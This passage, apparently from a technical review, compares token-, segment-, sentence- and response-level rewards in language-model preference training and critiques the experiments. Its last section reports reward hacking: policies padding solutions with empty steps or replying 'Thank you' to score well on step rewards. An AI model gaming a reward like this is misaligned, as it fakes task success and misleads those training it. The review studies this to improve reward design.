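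When training started from a model with no earlier preference training, TGDPO's results depended heavily on the source of its token rewards. It scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards from DPO and 26.9 with those from SimPO. Ordinary SimPO, a simpler method that uses no token rewards, scored 16.4, so TGDPO with DPO's rewards did worse than SimPO alone.

TGDPO had a more practical advantage in the PairRM setting, where it tolerated long training. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 41.7 to 30.7 when Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, whereas TGDPO achieved its score of 43.9 at that point.

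### A reward for each segment

A token is often only a fragment of a word, and its value may depend on what comes next. Yin and colleagues therefore reward segments, short runs of tokens that belong together. Their method works as follows:

1. The starting model reads a response and predicts each next token. Where its uncertainty (entropy) exceeds a cutoff, a new segment begins, because the middle of a phrase is usually easier to predict than the start of one.
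2. A reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average score to people's choices.
3. A normaliser subtracts a mean from each segment's score and divides by a standard deviation. Both depend on how far through the response the segment comes.
4. PPO receives each segment's reward in equal shares, one for each of its tokens.

With Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, this approach scored 31.1 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1 for a whole-response reward. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 34.0 and 31.3.

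Two hybrids help separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of where rewards are placed. When the segment model's average score was given only at the end of the response, the results fell to 27.2 and 30.9, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the segment model was no better at judging whole responses. This suggests that the gain came from giving rewards earlier, though the hybrid also replaced a sum of normalised scores with an average.

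The other hybrid used an ordinary reward model to score segments. It scored 14.4 on AlpacaEval 2, below the untrained model's 18.9, and its answers were less than half as long. RED also applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, but it uses the change in score as the reward, so the intermediate scores cancel in the total. If a method uses the scores themselves and most are negative, an extra segment usually lowers the total reward and the policy learns to stop early, which would explain the short answers.

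Normalisation mattered more than placement. The segment method scored 19.6 on AlpacaEval 2 without normalisation, 17.3 with one mean and standard deviation for all segments, and 20.3 with the mean and standard deviation of final segments only. All three are well below the whole-response reward's 27.1. Some sensitivity is expected, because fitting preferences to average segment rewards does not determine the reward for an extra segment, so normalisation has to set it. However, using a single mean for all segments also sets that reward, and it scored lowest.

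Yin and colleagues' normaliser can also change which response has the highest total reward, because it divides early and late segments by different amounts. A segment's relative position depends on the length of the full response, so its reward depends partly on later text, which can bias the gradient.

Yin and colleagues also tested how to distribute a segment's reward among its tokens. Splitting it equally scored 31.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length, while giving it all to one token scored 26.0. On Arena-Hard, without a length adjustment, giving it all to one token scored higher, at 39.1 versus 34.0. Answer length explains much of this disagreement between the benchmarks. Giving the reward to one token produced longer answers, and before the length adjustment both methods had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 34.5%.

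### Whether finer rewards are better

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each unit size and compared the resulting policies. Each cell gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Starting model | Whole response | Segment | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini Instruct | 27.1 / 31.3 | 31.1 / 34.0 | 27.8 / 27.2 |
| Phi-3.1-mini, fine-tuned only | 19.4 / 19.5 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 22.5 / 23.2 |
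| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned only | 21.2 / 18.7 | 25.1 / 30.4 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segment-level rewards did best in every comparison. Token-level rewards beat whole-response rewards on both fine-tuned models, but had mixed results on Phi-3-mini Instruct, which had already been through DPO. Lowering the entropy cutoff, which makes the segments smaller, also gave a weaker policy. The better cutoffs produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens.

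With Phi-3-mini Instruct, they also tried splitting by sentence, which scored 25.6 and 32.8. The splitter also cut at commas, colons and semicolons, so the pieces can easily be as short as the entropy-based segments. The difference in scores may therefore be due more to where the cuts fell than to how fine they were.

Scaling also complicates the comparison. Scores for the same segment rewards ranged from 17.3 to 31.1 depending on the normaliser, a wider gap than between any two unit sizes. Yin and colleagues tuned the other methods to try to make the comparison fair, but a token reward could easily lose just because its scale was slightly unsuitable.

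In Zhong and colleagues' timing experiment, delivering rewards per token worked better than delivering them per sentence. This result is compatible with Yin and colleagues' apparently conflicting one, because finer delivery can help PPO even if finer scores are harder to learn. Zhong and colleagues used the same token rewards throughout and changed only when PPO received them, while Yin and colleagues also changed what the reward model had to learn.

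PPO can also benefit from coarser units without any change in the reward. Chen and colleagues describe MA-RLHF as grouping tokens into larger "macro actions" to make credit assignment over long responses easier, but they object that fixing the groups in advance is too rigid. Grouping may help because it reduces how much PPO's advantage estimates discount distant rewards. If PPO treats every five tokens as one action, a reward 100 tokens away is 20 actions away, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ its weight in the estimate rises from about 0.6% to about 36%. Some of the benefit that papers attribute to dense rewards could therefore come from shortening the distance to the reward.

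### Whether token-level credit amplifies noise

Chen and colleagues argue most directly against ever-finer rewards. They argue that people's preferences are noisy and apply to whole responses, so dividing a score too finely can amplify the reward model's errors. They consider the sentence the natural unit, and their method, S2T-RLHF, allows only limited adjustments within each sentence.

S2T deletes single words from each sentence, up to three times, and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding change. From these few deletions it estimates how strongly the score depends on the sentence. A bargaining formula from game theory turns the estimates into shares, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The final step multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by a weight for each token:

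$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment (it isn't the $\lambda$ of advantage estimation). Because the weights can't be negative, every token keeps the sign of the response's advantage, so a false sentence in a highly rated answer still becomes more likely, though perhaps by less than the sentences around it.

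The network that weights the tokens trains on the policy's own loss, without labels for which words mattered. With the loss as Chen and colleagues write it, the network can lower the loss for a good response by giving more weight to words the policy already found likely, whether or not they contributed to the score. In their tests, pretraining the network didn't make training more stable. They conclude that stability comes from bounding the adjustments, which is a different explanation from choosing the right unit.

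Their main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with versions of S2T that used only the sentence stage or only the token stage. If sentences are the safer unit, the sentence-only version should do better. They compared each version with full S2T but never compared the two directly. The table gives full S2T's wins and losses in per cent, and the rest were ties.

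| Judge | Against sentence-only | Against token-only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5–35.4 | 48.6–41.6 |
| RM-Gemma-7B, a reward model | 49.5–44.6 | 52.2–43.5 |

The token-only version came much closer to S2T with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while the sentence-only version did with the reward model as the judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, leaving out ties, token-only would beat sentence-only about 57% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, and sentence-only would win about 52% of the time with the reward model, which is close to a draw. Against standard RLHF, token-only won 51.4–38.8, slightly better than sentence-only's 48.5–39.1. These results don't show that sentences are the better unit for answer quality.

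Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with stability, however. They measured how much PPO's objective changed from one step to the next and how far the policy moved from its starting point. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Objective change, steps 0–1,000 | Objective change, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
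| Sentence-only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Token-only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| S2T | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

Sentence-only was steadier than token-only, especially early on. But token-only was steadier than standard RLHF in both periods, contrary to what we would expect if finer credit amplified noise. S2T cut the early objective changes by a factor of 11, but the late ones by only about a third.

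S2T also ended up with 60% more KL divergence than standard RLHF, so its higher win rates come partly from comparing policies that drifted by different amounts. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which method drifted most. They name S2T in the main text, based on representative training curves, but token-only in the appendix, based on averages over three seeds.

The reported spreads are larger than most of these differences. For example, Sentence-only's early objective change is 0.0013 ± 0.0220. That can't be a standard deviation over three seeds, because three non-negative numbers can't have a standard deviation above about 1.7 times their mean. The spread may instead describe variation between training steps, in which case the table doesn't show how much each method's results would vary between runs.

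Another problem with the token-only version is that it also changed how credit was divided among sentences, giving each an equal share regardless of length. In a response with one sentence of 5 tokens and one of 20, each sentence gets half the credit, so on average a token in the short sentence has 2.5 times the normal weight and a token in the long one has 0.625 times. This imbalance exists before the network has adjusted anything, and it could itself disturb training.

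In a different ablation, Chen and colleagues shared the credit in proportion to sentence length, which removes the imbalance and leaves only the adjustments within sentences. The early objective change fell from 0.0062 to 0.0023, much closer to the sentence-only figure of 0.0013 and a fifth of the figure for standard RLHF. Most of the instability that they blamed on token-level credit seems to have come from splitting the credit equally between sentences.

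Their stress tests give the argument more support. At higher learning rates, the token-only version drifted from the starting model faster than the other versions. In one run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, about three times the normal setting, the rewards for ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T's remained stable. But S2T also limits every token's weight and mixes it with the ordinary advantage, and ABC and SCAR do neither, so we can't tell from this run whether S2T was stable because of the size of its units or because of these other differences.

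At the normal learning rate, S2T beat SCAR only narrowly, by 48.1–43.1 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 45.8–44.1 with the reward model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, SCAR won by 49.6–44.4 with the reward model as the judge. Token-level credit caused serious problems in these experiments only when the updates were unusually large.

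## Human labels that mark where a response goes wrong

ABC, SCAR, RED and S2T all relied on judgements of whole responses, whereas Wu and colleagues asked people to mark individual faults within each response. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, is the usual starting point for the claim that finer rewards produce better-aligned models.

"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" reports two experiments that test different things. In the toxicity experiment, both rewards came from the same toxicity score and differed in when the policy received them. In the question-answering experiment, the labels, the reward models and the timing all changed together.

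### Toxic text: the same total, paid sooner

GPT-2 large continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 web sentences known to draw toxic text out of language models. Perspective, a widely used classifier, gives a text a toxicity score $p$ between 0 and 1. The whole-response version of the reward was $1 - p(y)$. The sentence version ran Perspective again after every sentence and paid the drop in toxicity:

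$$r_j = p(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - p(y_1, \dots, y_j).$$

Suppose the score starts at 0 and goes to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 over three sentences. Each sentence's reward is the previous score minus the new one, so the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0.1, which add up to −0.5. The whole-response reward is 0.5. The sum is always 1 less than the whole-response reward, so rewarding each sentence this way is potential-based shaping and doesn't change which response is best.

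Wu and colleagues measured toxicity by scoring the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaging over prompts. This average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when another model (here GPT-2 XL) predicts the text less well. Perplexity was 9.58 before training, 11.75 with the whole-response reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards. These figures are averages over three runs. The gap between the two rewards is surprisingly large for continuations of at most 48 tokens, which have room for only a few sentences.

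The two versions also differed in their KL weight $\beta$. Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately and settled on 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for sentence rewards. They report that a lower $\beta$ reduces toxicity and raises perplexity, so some of the drop in toxicity could come from the looser penalty. But the looser penalty can't explain the lower perplexity, which suggests that sentence rewards did improve the trade-off between the two.

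The tuned value of $\lambda$ also differed, at 0.99 for the late reward and 0.95 for the other version. In a 48-token response, a reward at the end has a weight of about 62% in the first token's advantage when $\lambda$ is 0.99, but only 9% when it is 0.95, so it makes sense that the late reward needed the higher value. All four chosen settings were at the edge of the range searched, so either version might have done better outside it.

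Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity scores, so the experiment shows that sentence rewards helped PPO optimise Perspective's score. Human readers did not check whether the text was less offensive.

### How people marked errors

For question answering, Wu and colleagues used ambiguous questions, each accompanied by Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the other questions. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen through a qualification test, then marked errors in one answer to each of about 2,850 training questions. The workers looked for the three kinds of error described earlier (irrelevant text, false statements and missing information), using the passages to check facts. They also rewrote each answer to fix the marked errors.

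Pairs of workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error started and stopped. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether the whole answer was missing information. Wu and colleagues used these three units for their rewards because people could label them consistently.

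Wu and colleagues trained three reward models. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 otherwise, and the factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learned from pairs of answers as an ordinary reward model does. The team ranked those answers without human comparisons, by identifying the passage sentences each corrected answer drew on and measuring how well the sampled answers covered them.

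PPO received the combined reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$R_k(x, y, j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for the $j$th unit of the answer, and $T_j^k$ is that unit's last token. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

If the question is about Australia's capital, "Sydney is the capital of Australia." is relevant but false, so the reward at its full stop is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With "Canberra" instead, the reward is 0.8. Each further relevant, true sentence adds at least 0.8, so a longer answer can get more reward. An ordinary preference model gives one score per answer, however long, so the two rewards can also favour answers of different lengths.

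The relevance and factuality models read the entire answer before scoring any part of it. If the answer repeats itself, the penalty could fall on the first mention because of text that comes later. This is the hindsight problem described earlier for ABC, though it may be small here.

### What the evaluators preferred

The baseline, which Wu and colleagues call Preference RLHF, used an ordinary reward model. The same workers compared answers in pairs to produce its training data, and this took them about as long as marking errors, roughly six minutes per question. The workers then evaluated both trained policies on 200 test questions:

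| Judgement | Fine-Grained better | Tie | Preference RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

Fine-Grained RLHF's lead on overall quality, 61 answers to 49, is small enough to be chance. Its lead on completeness is clearer, at 39 to 19. Workers who marked errors in the answers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text from Fine-Grained RLHF. Preference RLHF produced more irrelevant text than the model did before reinforcement learning.

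The benefit was clearest on the specific faults that the workers had marked in the training data. Having the same workers evaluate the trained model is a fair way to test whether it learned their judgements, but other readers might weigh the faults differently.

The baseline performed weakly partly because of its reward model. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, calculated from the training data for the first two rows.

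| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69.6% | 52% |
| Factuality | 77.8% | 68% |
| Completeness | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | 57.2% | 50% |

Wu and colleagues say the gap between 57.2% and 70.9% supports their view that overall quality is more ambiguous than a single kind of fault. That is plausible, but the labels for the completeness pairs came from an automatic comparison with the passages, and such labels should be easier to predict than people's choices. Whatever the cause, Preference RLHF was optimising a reward that picked the preferred answer only slightly more often than chance. A more accurate reward should help no matter where in the answer the policy receives it.

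### Why the result doesn't isolate placement

Wu and colleagues suggest that their method won because of "more specific and localized training signals". Specific and localised are separate properties, and the experiment changed both of them, along with several other things:

| | Preference RLHF | Fine-Grained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What workers did | Compared whole answers | Marked and corrected errors |
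| Reward models | One | Three |
| Training data | 14,981 pairs | 15,438 sub-sentences, 5,011 sentences, 6,821 pairs |
| Where the reward arrives | Last token | End of each sub-sentence, sentence and answer |
| $\beta$ and $\lambda$ | 0.2 and 0.99 | 0.3 and 0.95 |

Their ablation removed one reward model at a time. The first two scores are the percentages of sub-sentences and sentences that the reward models judged free of error:

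| Reward models | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, as we would expect when every true sentence earns a reward. Without the factuality model, it gave short answers and made things up.

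But removing a reward model takes away its judgements as well as their placement, so a reward can look important in this ablation without being local. The completeness reward always came at the end of the answer, yet removing it cut the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12. Another experiment in the paper has the same limitation. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers from 110 to 75 and lowered factuality from 86% to 76%, but changing the weights would also shift the balance between the three faults if the policy received every reward at the end.

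The missing comparison would keep all three reward models and their weights, add up everything they award, and pay the total at the last token:

$$r_T = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_j R_k(x, y, j),$$

with the KL penalty applied as before. Every answer would earn the same total as in Fine-Grained RLHF, so at equal $\beta$ the best policy would be the same. An improvement from Preference RLHF to this version would come from the new judgements and reward models. Any further improvement from paying them locally would come from placement. Together with an ordinary preference score spread over the answer, these versions make up a two-by-two design.

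*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) combines detailed labels in a similar way, giving a response one point for each correct claim and subtracting a small fixed penalty for every claim it makes. The total is a single reward for the whole response, but training applies it only to the tokens that state claims.

### The same labels, paid at the end

The missing comparison does exist for factual errors, with AI labels in place of human ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 questions as follows:

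1. The policy answers a question, then splits its own answer into sentences and single factual statements.
2. It compares each statement with Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for hedged statements. It also rates how informative the statement is.
3. These labels become rewards. For Qwen, a correct statement earns 0.45 and a wrong one loses 1.7, before scaling by informativeness. Each sentence also earns a bonus for useful content.
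4. PPO receives the reward for truthfulness at the last token of each statement.

Wen and colleagues then changed where they applied the rewards. One version applied them at the end of each sentence, and another combined them into a single value for the response. They scored the results with FActScore, the share of an answer's facts that are correct, averaged over answers. The table shows the average FActScore across three test sets and a pooled share of correct facts, calculated from the numbers of correct and inaccurate facts they reported. The pooled share gives more weight to answers with more facts.

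| Where the reward arrives | Qwen, FActScore | Qwen, pooled | Llama, FActScore | Llama, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.8% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 67.6% |
| One value per response | 65.1% | 66.1% | 64.7% | 71.5% |
| End of each sentence | 65.5% | 66.7% | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| End of each statement | 66.8% | 67.5% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

Finer placement accounts for most of the improvement in FActScore. The single value produced 1.3 points of Qwen's 3.0-point gain and only 0.8 of Llama's 4.7. But for Llama's pooled share, the single value produced 3.9 points of the 4.4-point gain. How much placement mattered therefore depends heavily on whether we average over answers or over facts.

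Part of the advantage may also come from the settings. Wen and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.95 throughout, which gives distant rewards little weight, whereas Wu and colleagues chose 0.99 for rewards at the end after a search. The labels weren't identical either, because the policy judged its own responses, so each version's judge changed as it trained. Wen and colleagues don't specify whether the single value was a sum or an average, and an average would reward long answers differently from a sum.

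Where the reward was placed also affected how often the models answered. When asked for biographies, Llama answered 79% of the time with statement rewards and 88% with a single value, while Qwen answered 59% and 65% of the time. FActScore leaves out questions that a model declines, so some of the improvement may come from declining the hard ones.

Even so, this is the closest test of reward placement among the factuality experiments covered here. It suggests that applying rewards from the same labels locally can help modestly when PPO would otherwise rely on a late reward.

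### Penalising only the wrong words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, come close to the missing comparison with a newer algorithm and a separate judge. Their task was to answer from supplied documents without adding anything that the documents don't support. One baseline used GRPO with a single reward, the proportion of correct claims in the answer. BALTO uses the same verifier but gives each token its own advantage:

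$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a token that makes a claim wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a correct claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N^-$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of tokens of the first two kinds. If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 30 tokens in correct claims, each of the 30 gets 0.1. The positive and negative advantages cancel, so the policy gains nothing by padding an answer with safe facts. An answer with no errors produces no update.

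The table gives the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, then an informativeness score relative to the untrained model. FSPO, another baseline, checks each step and then adjusts GRPO's advantages at each token.

| Model and dataset | GRPO, one reward | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 94.5 / 95.2 | 94.8 / 97.3 | 97.5 / 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 92.0 / 73.8 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 98.4 / 71.1 |
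| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 91.7 / 51.1 | 59.4 / 82.0 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 88.0 / 92.8 | 95.8 / 98.5 | 99.0 / 96.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 93.1 / 50.9 | 87.3 / 57.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 78.2 / 43.6 | 77.4 / 42.9 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO beat the single reward on faithfulness in all six cases, by 0.8 to 11 points. FSPO also works at the token level, but it scored lower than the single reward in four of the six.

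BALTO's lead comes both from where it places rewards and from information that the baseline lacks. If an answer gives the wrong growth rate, the baseline's reward reflects only that one claim was false, while BALTO's verifier identifies the wrong figure. When Li and colleagues penalised the whole false claim instead, the 8-billion-parameter model's faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, well below the 91.7% for GRPO with one reward. Removing the positive advantages lowered it to 78.2%, and fixing them at 1 lowered it to 49.6%. Local rewards did better than a single reward only when positive and negative advantages were well balanced and the labels were very precise.

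The labels also have to be accurate. Marking 20% of the correct tokens as wrong cut faithfulness to 76.5%. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to limit such damage by trusting some verdicts more than others. They remove the most relevant evidence and run the verifier again. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably didn't rest on that evidence, so it gets a low weight $w$. The advantage for the tokens of a claim is then

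$$(1 - w)A + w\,r\,|A|,$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and $r$ runs from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). With $A = 1$, $r = -0.8$ and $w = 0.7$, a false claim in a good answer gets −0.26. With $w = 0.2$, it gets 0.64, almost as if nobody had checked it.

Labelling more tokens doesn't necessarily help. In an ablation from *Text2Grad* (2025), labels on individual tokens performed substantially worse than labels on phrases. The token labels covered about 70% of the text, mostly verbs and function words.

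### Goodfire's rewards from inside the model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports one of the largest recent reductions in hallucination. Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Gemma-3-12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Some probes find factual claims in an answer and estimate which are false. The policy then responds briefly to each suspect claim in a separate context, keeping, retracting or correcting it. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores.

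Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of the reduction comes from the checking system that runs when the model is used. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it accounts for 35 points, because the model writes more carefully afterwards. The errors that the corrections fix account for another 13 points, and only 10 come from the trained policy making fewer errors unaided. The 58% also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and choosing the best.

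Prasad and colleagues checked whether the unaided policy had simply become more cautious. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

These controls make the 10-point improvement more credible, but they don't test whether the placement of rewards matters. The method is local because it splits the task into claim-sized pieces. Within each piece, the policy gets one score for its whole correction, much as in standard RLHF. Testing placement would require a version that combines the scores for all the corrections to an answer, which the main comparisons don't include.

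### Whether factuality gains hold up

Gains like these don't always hold outside the original experiment. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original settings and then with a shared base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but none reproduced in full.

The most relevant of the five is FactAlign, which adds a sentence-level term to its training loss. Its published gain was 24.8 points on a measure that combines accuracy and detail. When Amatya and colleagues retrained it, the score fell by 2.64 points. They had left out a mixture of general-purpose training data, and omitting it also turned the gain into a small loss in the original paper's ablation. FactAlign's improvement therefore depended on the data mixture and not just on its sentence-level objective.

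On the shared base model, FactAlign's accuracy was 34.3% on biographies and 59.8% on general factual questions, compared with 35.1% and 61.8% for the untrained model. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across all five methods, only two improvements over the untrained model were significant. One was small and appeared after irrelevant claims were removed, and the other came from one-sentence answers. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small adapters and shorter training than in the original papers, so larger runs might do better.

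They also found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the biographies from every method that produced long ones. Removing these claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points. A reward that checks claims one by one can encourage irrelevant claims, just as Wu and colleagues' policy copied from the passages when it was trained without a relevance model.

The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered accuracy by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, statement-level placement raised FActScore by only 1.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama, so a different way of checking facts could plausibly change that result too.

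## Feedback on steps and its effect on reward hacking

A solution to a mathematics problem can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Outcome supervision gives that solution full credit because it scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step and gives it less. The two methods can therefore rank solutions differently. Redistributing the outcome reward across steps can't remove this difference, because each solution's total reward stays the same.

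Some researchers hope that judging steps will also prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. In experiments, step rewards have prevented some kinds of hacking and created others. The results depended largely on how training combined the step rewards and whether later rewards still counted towards earlier steps.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

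*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. Human raters checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

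At test time, the models again wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
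| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models gave wrong answers about equally often, but the outcome-trained model reasoned badly much more often. In one solution, it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly concluding that someone needs 12 face masks every two days.

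The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rates of faulty reasoning in those rows were 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. The comparison also varied how much information the model received, since a human solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer at most four.

The other rows weaken the case for step labels. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Training the policy against this model cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human judgements of steps. When training started from human solutions, the process reward model did no better than the outcome reward model, though the process model was trained on only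 1,560 labelled solutions.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used reward models to choose among 1,860 solutions per competition problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. But they used these models only to choose between finished solutions, so a policy had no chance to learn to exploit them.

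Later reasoning models relied mainly on outcomes. Zhang recounts that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 developed long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. So strong reasoning doesn't require step labels. But these successes are mostly measured in correct answers, and Uesato and colleagues' first two rows show how much faulty reasoning that measure can miss.

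### How a policy exploits step rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a process reward model's scores to a reward for correct answers and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. The policy learned to pad its solutions with short, empty steps. On a question about a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, followed by meaningless steps that still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The solution's total reward was about 146, of which a correct answer could have contributed only 1. Final accuracy was lower than with the correct-answer reward alone.

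A step such as "Understand pattern" isn't false, so a model that looks for mistakes is unlikely to give it a low score. When positive scores are added up, every extra step raises the total. Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so padding can't raise the total. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so most of the scores cancel, much as they do in RED. Both made training more stable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, a penalty of 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the right answer.

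Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The reasoning is that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Here is an invented solution whose third step is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
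|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return using the sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Return using the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, even the wrong step has a positive return. Padding the start with a harmless step that scores 0.9 would raise the total to 2.7 but leave the minimum at −0.5.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation to this rule. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then adds up the results as usual.

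Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both versions. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. In one example, the sum raised the probability of solution steps that made a plan and lowered the probability of the incorrect steps that carried it out, which would teach the policy to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking final answers, and the policy needed only about 30% as many training steps as it did with final-answer checking.

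Taking the minimum over step rewards only delayed the hacking. Around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that used process rewards alone. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you" or nothing at all. The reward model scored each step without information about whether anything followed, so a harmless remark could score well. Such a reply contains no wrong steps, so taking the minimum doesn't penalize the missing solution.

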